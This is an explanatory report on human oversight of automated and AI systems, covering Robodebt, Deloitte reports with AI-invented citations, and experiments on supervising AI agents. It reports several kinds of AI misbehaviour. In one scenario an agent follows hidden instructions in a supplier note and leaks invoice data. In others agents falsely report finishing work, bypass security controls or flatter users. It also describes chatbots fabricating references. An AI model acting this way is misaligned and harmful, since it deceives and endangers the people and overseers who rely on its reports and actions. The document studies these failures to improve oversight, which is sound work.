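The 2024 and 2026 findings on Campbell are compatible, because an official can handle warnings badly without being corrupt, and the anti-corruption investigators examined only specific events.

### Whether training could have helped

Taylor and Simpson had already recognised the fault, so training them to spot errors would have achieved very little. Training them to report problems would not have helped much either, since Taylor raised it with at least five people or offices, up to the secretary.

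Newer staff might have benefited more from training. Human Services increasingly hired people on short-term contracts, and in 2018 it began using workers from labour-hire companies. Many of them had presumably never seen the old process, so they may have had nothing to compare Robodebt with. An hour of training on how benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, with an example like the one above, could plausibly have taught them to recognise a false debt. But their reports would have gone to the same department that had ignored Taylor's.

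Legal training might have improved the original proposal. A 2014 document from the compliance branch claimed that the law already allowed averaging, but the section it relied on permitted averaging only in specific circumstances. Neither Britton nor Ryman was a lawyer, and someone who knew welfare law could have corrected them. However, Social Services objected in January 2015, and the proposal still went ahead.

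Training could instead teach managers how to respond when staff raise a concern. For instance, a manager could pick 50 recent debts at random, ask an experienced officer to check each one against the employer's records, and count how many were wrong. This would have shown, with little work, whether Taylor's claim was correct. But managers under pressure to deliver savings may not want to know the answer, and a course is unlikely to change that.

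Staff could also have taken their concerns outside the department. Taylor's files might have helped the Ombudsman, because a false debt is harder to explain away than a disputed legal opinion. But tribunal members had already overturned individual debts, and the scheme had continued.

### Recommendations on staff feedback

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would affect people in Taylor's position. It addressed them mainly to Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services.

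- Services Australia should genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs and introduces new programmes (13.1).
- Frontline staff should have better ways to give feedback, and managers should have constructive processes for reviewing and responding to it (13.2).
- The government should explore setting up an internal college at Services Australia to teach staff what they need to know for their duties (23.5).
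- Senior executives at Services Australia should spend some time in frontline roles (23.6).

In November 2023 the government accepted all of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and Services Australia said it would implement those specific to the agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that by March 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. That statement did not cover staff feedback, so it's unclear how far Services Australia had got with recommendations 13.1 and 13.2 in 2025 and 2026.

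Early consultation looks the most promising of these measures. Before a Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, its savings were not in the budget and officials had not had to defend it in public, so a compliance officer's objection would have been easier to accept. Better feedback processes could help staff whose concerns never get past a supervisor. But recommendation 13.2 leaves the response to management and gives staff no independent person to turn to if management rejects a warning. Taylor would have needed such a person because she had already taken her concerns to the top of her department.

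## AI-assisted consultancy reports that governments accepted with false references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine another automated welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people who don't meet the conditions of their payments. DEWR wanted to know whether the system's computer code followed the law. The review cost about A$440,000. DEWR released the results on 14 August 2025, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Eight days later a journalist told the department that some of the books and articles Deloitte cited did not exist.

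### How Deloitte used AI

Deloitte (2025) explained its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance. For the main task, comparing the code with legislation and policy, Deloitte proposed an AI tool based on ChatGPT and set out the risks. DEWR agreed after an internal assessment, and the tool ran in DEWR's own cloud account.

The false references came from a separate use of AI at the end of the project. Staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI system, to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format the citations. They entered the source list and draft citations with an instruction to complete them in a set style. This is risky because a language model can fill a gap in a citation with a plausible but wrong title or page number. DEWR's agreement had covered only the analysis of code.

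Everyone on the Deloitte team had taken training in the responsible use of AI, which included checking all output against the sources. In a letter dated 2 September, Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the output in line with the training but missed some errors. Six weeks later, its chief executive accepted in an apology to DEWR (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Either way, a team trained to check AI output still delivered false references. One case can't show how often trained teams catch them.

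### What was false

Rishniw (2025), a set of emails and letters to and from DEWR's deputy secretary Tania Rishniw, includes the journalist's first query. It concerned four works:

- two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed
- an article by Carolyn Adams that also did not appear to exist
- a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title.

A second query, on 27 August, concerned a 2019 court case in which Deanna Amato had challenged Robodebt. Deloitte had misspelt the judge's name and attributed a quotation from the judge to paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that had no such paragraphs. It had also given the case number of an unrelated migration case.

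DEWR (2025) later released a line-by-line check of the references, apparently by its own staff. They divided the final report's footnotes into 140 entries and marked 46 for review. In 23 of these, they could not find the source or thought it did not exist. Three of the 23 were not invented works: one was the Amato case, another cited sections missing from a real law, and the third was an Act that staff had found when checking Deloitte's earlier Statement of Assurance. The other 20 entries, 14% of the total, referred to 13 different works, some of which may be real but obscure. The 20 entries don't include one of the invented books attributed to Crawford, because staff treated it as a misprint for a real book.

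### What DEWR staff checked before accepting the report

On 1 July, three days before the final version was due, an assistant director at DEWR sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues". Nine were about broken links in the footnotes and three about page numbers. Three of the links led to pages that did not exist, and most of the others had a stray space in the address.

So somebody at DEWR did look closely at the footnotes, but testing links could not have exposed the invented works, because none of the works that staff could not find in the later check came with a web address. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues made a similar mistake when they ran checks that could not reveal the planted fault.

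The released emails don't show anyone searching for a cited book or article before DEWR accepted the report. Staff may have lacked time, because the schedule gave them until the end of the next day to comment on this draft. The words "assurance review" may also have given them too much confidence in the report. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the work was advisory and did not follow Australian auditing standards.

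Knowledge of AI might have helped with one clue. Two web addresses in the final report ended in fragments such as "+2dewr.gov.au+2", which look like source labels copied by accident from a chatbot's answer. Someone who often used a chatbot to search the web might have recognised them and asked how Deloitte had prepared the footnotes.

### How the errors came out

HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* credits Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, with first exposing the false references. Crawford works at the same university, so he may have been better placed than most to notice a book attributed to her that he had never heard of. DEWR learned about the problem from the journalist, seven weeks after the report's date. The Department of Finance also learned of it from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and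 measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

Deloitte's first explanations were unreliable. On 22 August it wrote in a draft press statement that the content of every cited article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, but some of the cited books did not exist. DEWR's deputy secretary declined to approve the statement. That evening Deloitte assured her in writing that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out the false quotation, which was in the main text.

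Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that AI had contributed to the errors and that it had informed DEWR of the cause. On 8 September Rishniw wrote that nobody had told DEWR about the role of AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its account and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte repaid it and later conceded that it had not initially told DEWR about the AI, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article. By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm.

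Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October. The correction notice, quoted in Region (2025), acknowledged errors in the citations and the Amato summary but did not give AI as the cause. DEWR replaced that version too on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). It doesn't describe the new corrections, but the full review evidently missed something that needed correcting.

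### What a non-specialist could have found

Most of the known faults required patience to find but no knowledge of welfare law.

| Fault | How to find it | Subject knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| A book that does not exist | Search the publisher's catalogue | None |
| A quotation from missing paragraphs | Open the court orders | None |
| Another case's number | Look up the number | None |
| A real article under the wrong title | Search for the title | None |
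| An article that may not support the claim | Read it and compare it with the claim | Welfare policy and law |

The Carney citation had both of the last two faults, if the journalist was right. Deloitte had cited the article to support building the system from flexible, separate components. The journalist said the article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality" (attaching conditions to welfare payments). Deloitte replied that Carney was concerned that such conditions made systems inflexible, whereas Deloitte's design would leave room for human assessment. A non-specialist could find the wrong title in a minute or two but would struggle to settle this disagreement.

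Staff can get even simple checks wrong. Deloitte had cited one article by Carney to two different law journals, and DEWR's staff found the article but marked both citations as accurate. They also flagged many harmless faults, such as a misspelt name or an outdated edition. If an overseer reported all 46 entries as equally serious, readers could miss the invented works among them.

Deloitte and DEWR maintained that the false references did not affect the findings. This is plausible for the findings about code, because Deloitte based those on the system itself, internal documents and interviews. Rudge noted that some false references had been replaced by five or more real ones, and argued that the original claims may never have been based on evidence.

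Deloitte's corrections support him to some extent. The firm said it had given the AI tools a complete list of sources, so it should have been able to restore the originals. Instead, it proposed the same book chapter, without page numbers, for all six citations of one invented book. It replaced the Adams article with her paper about the office of the information commissioner and another paper on regulation. The original list may have been incomplete, or the team may have written some claims first and looked for sources afterwards. A false reference is therefore a good reason to ask for the evidence behind the claim, even if the contractor offers a replacement.

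### How many references to check

An overseer doesn't have to check every reference to discover a problem. If 10% of the references in a long list are false, the chance that 20 chosen at random include at least one false reference is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

In Deloitte's Australian report, 20 of the 140 entries were untraceable, so a random check of 20 entries would have had a higher chance, about 96%, of finding at least one. If each search took five minutes, the check would have taken 100 minutes.

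The table compares this with a hypothetical report in which only four of 400 references are false. The percentages are the chance of finding at least one false reference.

| References checked | 10% false | Deloitte's report: 20 of 140 | Invented report: 4 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 19% |

An overseer would need to check about 165 of the hypothetical report's references to have an 88% chance of finding a false one. Finding no false references in a sample of 20 is evidence against widespread fabrication, but only weak evidence against a handful of false references.

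The overseer also has to choose references at random. Someone who started at the front of Deloitte's report would have gone through 15 entries before reaching the Adams article, the first that staff couldn't trace. Someone who checked only references with links would have found none of the 20. The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises a false reference when she sees one, but DEWR's own staff made some mistakes.

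If the overseer finds that a work cited in the sample doesn't exist, she can send the report back and ask for proof of every source without judging the rest of the report herself.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

In March 2023 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte to plan how it would recruit and keep health workers. The contract was worth C$1.1 million, according to the provincial government's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023). The plan eventually cost C$1.6 million, and the province published it in May 2025.

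On 22 November, about six months after Newfoundland and Labrador's healthcare plan became public, the local news outlet The Independent revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan contained false citations. VOCM reported that at least four of the cited works did not appear to exist. One was a supposed journal article on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally that was never published, according to CTV News.

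Anyone could have searched for that title, but the published accounts credit the journalists with finding the errors and mention no earlier concern among the department's staff. The province also had a warning two months before the story, in September, when Radio-Canada reported false citations in another major provincial report, on education. A random check of other recent reports might then have found the problem in the health plan, although a small sample could easily have missed the few known false citations in its 526 pages.

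These citations may have mattered more than the Australian ones. According to Fortune (2025), the plan relied on made-up papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses, and the province was using the plan to guide ten years of hiring. A non-specialist could have checked whether a cited paper existed, but it would have taken someone who understood health economics to work out whether local recruitment was still good value without it.

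Deloitte Canada accepted responsibility for the quality of its work but stood by its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the firm said AI had supported a small number of citations but had not written the report. The health department sensibly required Deloitte to review every citation and report back, but this left the checking to the firm that had made the errors.

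### Disclosure duties and contract terms

Deloitte's internal policy already required staff to tell clients about AI use, and the firm admitted to DEWR that staff had not followed it. DEWR also had a working approval process, which it had used for the analysis of code. The citation work never went through that process, perhaps because the team saw it as only formatting.

In response, Australia's Department of Finance wrote to every government agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the standard of its work. Officials told senators in December that the department was also reviewing the firm's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). It was still undecided then whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Newfoundland and Labrador promised a strict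 review of AI use, while an opposition party demanded regulations, according to The Independent's *NDP calls for artificial intelligence regulations*.

None of these steps was itself a new contract term, and none included a test of whether disclosure leads clients to find more errors. Disclosure could show an overseer where to look. If Deloitte had told DEWR that an AI tool had completed the footnotes, the assistant director who tested the links might also have searched for the books. But a disclosure term depends on the contractor being honest and someone at the client acting on the information.

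A contract could instead require a link or a copy of the relevant page for every source. An invented book would then show up as a missing link or page, whether or not the contractor admitted to using AI. The client could also withhold the final payment until someone had checked a random sample of the sources. Both terms seem cheap enough to try, though they would do little about real sources that don't support the claims.

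### Why exposed cases don't show how often checks succeed

These two cases became public because the checks before publication failed. Like the audits and inquiries discussed earlier, they can't show how often such checks succeed, because the public will probably never hear about an invented book that an official found in a draft.

Databases of AI failures have the same limitation and can easily miss even publicly reported failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew on two public collections of reported incidents. In a small comparison of entries with "agent" in the title, only six of 30 distinct incidents appeared in both collections.

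The Department of Finance's letter to other agencies could uncover more problems, but an agency that had overlooked false references would have no concerns to report. Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing reports at random, checking the references in the first drafts and published versions, and reading the comments the client made in between.

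## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Researchers can count the faults people miss in an AI agent's work by planting the faults themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues did this in the coding experiment described earlier, where participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Other researchers have tested whether people stop an agent from acting unsafely, and whether they can correct an AI system that knows more than they do. None of these studies put someone like the office manager in charge of an agent for months, so the results apply to her only in part.

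### The billing task

Each participant in the coding experiment worked through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. For each task, participants read the requirements and asked the agent to write the code. They could then read, edit or run it, or ask the agent about it. They could not move on until the code passed an automatic check, but the researchers had told them that a pass did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

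One task was the billing program mentioned earlier, which works out what each member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A refund should reduce the total, while a cancelled charge should not affect it. The planted fault made the program ignore refunds as well as cancellations. With some invented amounts, a participant who tested the program would have seen these totals:

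| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. Someone who tried a cancelled charge would have tested a genuine requirement but learned nothing about refunds.

Nine of the 12 participants who faced the refund fault fixed it, the best result for any task. Most people know what a refund should do, which probably helped. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, and the fault made it merge back-to-back classes too. Only one of 12 participants fixed it.

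The office manager might therefore do better than her lack of programming experience suggests when a fault breaks a business rule she knows well. If she had a safe way to run the payment program, she could test it without reading its code by entering a made-up supplier with one invoice and one credit note for the same amount. But she would have to think of credit notes herself, whereas the participants had a written list of requirements.

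### Skill, confidence and time

Participants who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginners' fix rate of 16.7% represents about two fixes in only 12 tasks, and one more would have raised it to 25%. Across all 36 participants, the link between skill and success was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.34), and a link at least that strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

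Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, and everyone had to solve a practice problem in Python without the agent's help, so the experiment doesn't show how people who can't program at all would do.

Participants were usually confident even when they had missed a silent defect, and only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.12 out of 5 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so a manager would learn very little by asking overseers whether they were sure. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so ran the tests and accepted it.

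Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. Some people describe all their work as thorough, so asking one overseer whether she had checked this week's file more or less carefully than usual would be much more useful than comparing two overseers' ratings.

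Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they caught (10.8 minutes) as on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have exposed the missed defects. However, participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

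### What happened after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less once a system seemed to be doing well. One recalled an invented article in an AI's answer that "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore varied the order of the tasks to see whether a visible failure would make people more careful afterwards.

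| When the silent defect appeared | Tasks | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure in that round | 36 | 38.9% |
| Directly after the visible failure | 24 | 50% |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 11 | 9.1% |

These figures could mean that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only until the agent gets something right. If so, an overseer who has just caught an obvious mistake would check the next piece of work most carefully and become careless soon afterwards.

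There are good reasons to doubt this. The 9.1% is one fix in 11 tasks by six people, and if they had merely stopped being alert, their rate should have returned to about 39% rather than fallen far below it. Chance may have contributed, as may fatigue, since the silent defect always came last for this group. The two groups that had already seen a visible failure also fixed 13 defects between them, but their reported overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the missing fix belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

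More data support the finding that participants improved between the experiment's two rounds. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They did more than the compulsory test about 91% of the time in both rounds, but they got better at recognising the faults their checks exposed, doing so in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

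Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. One participant, who had thought all three were fine, learned that one had failed and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The feedback may have taught people to check better, but practice with the software could have done the same. Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers also don't report a false alarm rate, so it's unclear whether participants became better judges or just more suspicious.

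### Approving an agent's actions

Supervising an agent often means approving its actions one at a time, since many agents ask for permission before doing something consequential, such as sending a file. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own but break a rule because of what the agent did earlier.

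Suppose someone tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The file name is ordinary and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a reviewer who sees only this request can't tell that the file contains data the auditor wasn't supposed to get.

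The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
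| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. They did better when they also saw the exact details, and better still when the original instructions and the log were added. The researchers added the instructions and the log together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

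The fourth screen put the relevant facts next to each other. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from the full invoice data and that sending it would pass that file to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the facts with the original instructions. Reviewers who saw this screen approved fewer unsafe requests than those who had the log, but the gain is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated it at 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 20 points better to 4 points worse.

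Reviewers refused more sound requests as they saw more information, so some of the improvement could have come from greater suspicion. The sensitivity measure $d'$ helps to separate suspicion from the ability to tell unsafe requests from sound ones. Treating each refusal as a flag and pooling the decisions for each screen gives a $d'$ of about 1.3 for the short description, rising to 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 as the screens show more information. So reviewers with more information were also better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

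Their false alarms would still be a problem at work, where unsafe requests are presumably much rarer than one in two. If 2% of requests were unsafe, about nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, even at the best screen's rates. People might also pay less attention if nearly every request were safe, and so miss more unsafe ones.

The experiment used only correct statements of the consequence. In practice, software has to work out the consequence. When Hossain and colleagues tested their software on 120 unsafe cases, it missed seven and could not decide on six more. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong statement. Non-specialists would find this especially hard, because they rely on the statement to make sense of the log.

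The researchers also let the software block actions without asking anyone. In simulated runs with one agent, this cut unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The runs used different cases from the experiment with volunteers, so the error rates aren't directly comparable. But for a rule that software can check, such as "send totals only", automatic blocking looks more promising than relying on a non-specialist to refuse. People could then concentrate on cases the software can't decide.

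### Approval fatigue

Reviewers in that experiment made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. Someone who uses an agent all day may have to make far more. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. It also argues that using AI agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them.

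Mitchell and colleagues base part of their argument on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and becomes less prepared to step in when the machine fails. This applies most directly to experts who lose skill through lack of use. Mitchell and colleagues worry instead that non-specialists who hand a task to an agent from the start may never learn enough to judge it.

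These mechanisms are plausible and have support from older research on automation, but the paper doesn't measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in, which matters for choosing a remedy. If attention drops after 20 requests, an organisation could limit how many each person handles, but occasional rotation might work better if it drops after months of good results.

Reviewers in the approval study also rated the two screens that showed the agent's work in most detail as much more demanding than the short description. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, to find a better way to present the record of its steps. Their new interface cut the time people took to find errors, but without a significant gain in accuracy. According to Hossain and colleagues, it also increased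 people's false confidence. A faster check is useful to someone who reviews many files, but an organisation shouldn't assume that people who finish sooner and feel more confident have found more faults.

Watching the agent as it works has drawbacks too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. One agent that was supposed to subscribe to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising, because it treated this as a necessary step. People who supervised an agent live could override it, which helped them avoid more of the manipulative designs. But supervision also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort, and some of the designs still worked.

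*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how 17 developers supervised software agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite it for the finding that experienced developers often save effort by treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the plan is accurate and the tests are good. When something seems wrong, a developer can look at the code, but a non-specialist may understand only the plan and the test results.

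### Failures that users expect to miss

The most serious failures may be among those that are harder to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 posts from online forums about AI and sorted the complaints about agents into 23 types of failure. One user, for example, found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when it hadn't properly updated one of them. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

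Participants tended to rate the more severe types of failure as harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). For instance, they considered an agent bypassing a security control very serious and thought they might easily miss it. They weren't very worried about an agent asking for permission too often, which is hard to miss.

These ratings are opinions from participants who didn't have to find any failures, so the correlation doesn't show how often people detect them. Each type also had only 14 to 17 raters. Familiarity may explain part of the pattern, because participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Common, visible failures would therefore get lower severity ratings and higher noticeability ratings than unfamiliar ones.

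Only one of 14 raters said an agent had exposed their information, but such a leak could easily happen without the user finding out.

People had trouble recalling even the failures they had noticed. Mittal and colleagues first asked the 73 participants for an example of an agent failing to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised all 23 types from their own experience. For instance, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 participants who rated it recognised it.

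Staff who are asked whether they have had any problems with an agent will therefore probably give an incomplete answer. A short list of example problems could help them remember more without requiring technical knowledge. It could also prompt false alarms, which this study didn't measure.

### How ordinary users check AI output

The participants in most of these studies knew a lot about AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted in May 2025. The sample matched the US population on characteristics such as age, gender and income. The survey covered generative AI systems, such as chatbots, but didn't ask specifically about agents.

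Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. 13% said they always checked. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine.

People may say they check more than they do, and even an honest answer is weak evidence of how many errors they find. In the coding experiment, participants nearly always did some extra checking but missed most of the silent defects. The office manager could look over the payment file every Friday, truthfully say that she always checks, and still miss the credit notes every time.

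About 11% of respondents said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. This sensibly saves time when errors are obvious, but it can't catch defects with no visible signs. It also works worst for people who know little about the subject, because fewer mistakes will look odd to them.

Other respondents had stopped checking because the system had usually been right, or because checking took up the time they were using AI to save. This could be reasonable for casual use, and several respondents said they didn't use AI for anything important. It would be riskier for someone whose organisation relies on them to catch errors.

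Respondents also marked words they liked or disliked in sample notices about AI. They preferred advice to double-check the results over general warnings that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know how to check them. Most already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they would have learned little from another warning.

### Overseers who know less than the system

Checking gets harder when the AI system knows more than the overseer. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people could supervise such systems. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone, which suggested that the people chatting with it were using the conversation to spot its mistakes.

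Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the records of those conversations and offered a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On questions of general and academic knowledge, participants did best when they sent the model no messages. Those who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong.

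This doesn't show that talking to the model did any harm, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to finish, so few could have known the answers without help. The explanation is still a plausible guess about one part of the data.

This strategy could score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses the other 60, getting a quarter of those right, so she scores 55 alone. The model scores 65 and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, of which 39 are right, they score 79 together.

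More generally, if $k$ is the share of questions she knows and $m$ is the model's accuracy, the combined score is

$$k + (1-k)m = m + k(1-m)$$

She corrects the model's errors only on questions she already knows, so the share of its errors that she corrects is simply $k$.

| Invented scenario | Model alone | Person and model | Model's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows 40%, model is 65% accurate | 65% | 79% | 14 of 35 |
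| She knows 40%, model is 95% accurate | 95% | 97% | 2 of 5 |
| She knows 10%, model is 90% accurate | 90% | 91% | 1 of 10 |

As the model improves, the overseer adds less to their combined score. If the work also becomes harder for her to judge, she corrects a smaller share of the remaining errors. An organisation that looked only at the final results could see them improve and conclude that its oversight was working, even though nobody was checking anything outside the overseer's knowledge.

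This strategy is still useful to an organisation that only wants better answers. It makes sense for the office manager to correct a supplier's address she knows and leave the programming to the agent. But her approval of the payment file is then no evidence that the program is correct, and the director may not realise this.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people could do better by researching a subject they didn't know. They recruited 106 British freelancers and asked each to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, then saw the one chosen by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Participants then spent about 20 minutes per question looking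 for evidence online, without using AI.

Participants got 74% of the questions right. The model had got 75% right, so they could have done just as well by accepting every answer. The half of participants who also received questions from the model meant to guide their research scored 73%. Participants may still have corrected some wrong answers while rejecting a similar number of right ones.

When the model was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after doing their own research. They moved less strongly towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research had some value. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support, but people who don't know a subject may miss a contradiction because they wouldn't recognise it.

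The model's guidance didn't solve this problem. When the model had answered a question wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who follows checks written by the system under review may spend a lot of time confirming things that aren't in doubt.

This experiment is probably the closest to the position of a non-specialist, because most participants would have known little about the subjects they were judging. But they evaluated single answers, whereas someone supervising an agent may have other evidence to check, such as a supplier's statement or a bank balance. The office manager doesn't have to understand the program to notice that it paid a supplier more than the supplier's statement showed was due. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but that wouldn't help her recognise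 the mistakes that remain.

### Non-technical overseers and reporting

None of these experiments provides a detection rate for people with no technical background who supervise an agent's work. The coding experiment required basic Python. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, 45% of participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research. All 17 participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* were developers, 12 of them at one technology company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. The volunteers in the approval study may have included people with no technical background, but the researchers don't report whether they did. Recchia and colleagues tested people who lacked subject knowledge, but those people weren't supervising agents.

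In the other experiments, as in the coding experiment, participants could act on a suspicion without having to report it to anyone. The office manager might have to interrupt the director and admit that she doesn't understand the program, and she could turn out to be wrong. She may therefore need to be much more certain than the participants were before she acts. If so, the experiments' results would overstate how many failures someone like her would report.

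The survey of experienced users gives limited evidence of how people respond to failures when nobody requires them to report. Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would do differently in the longer term after a failure. They sorted the answers into changing the agent's permissions, changing its instructions, checking its work by hand, and various less common responses. People who control their own agent can do all of these themselves. An employee who can't change the agent's settings has fewer options, so reporting becomes more important.

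Organisations may nevertheless hand more of this responsibility to non-specialists. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), based on interviews in public bodies, argues that central teams can't oversee agents alone. Agents produce so many events that passing them all between the departments using the agents and a separate governance team would take too much communication. The paper concludes that the departments need to take on much of the oversight, but that some should remain central.

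This could put the job closer to people who know what the work should look like. A payments clerk will probably recognise a strange payment sooner than a central AI team would. But Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that organisations often rely on users for safety without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents effectively. Those users may then take the blame for failures that other people's decisions helped cause. It argues that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them should share the responsibility. For the office manager, that could mean having a supplier statement to compare with each payment file, the power to stop a payment, and someone who understands the program and will investigate when she asks.

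## Experiments on training people to catch errors

Supplier statements and the power to stop a payment will help the office manager only if she checks the agent's work. In a series of experiments, psychologists in Berlin found that people check a machine more carefully after practising with one that fails than after being warned that it might fail. The benefit may cover only the kind of failure they practised with.

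### The simulated life-support system

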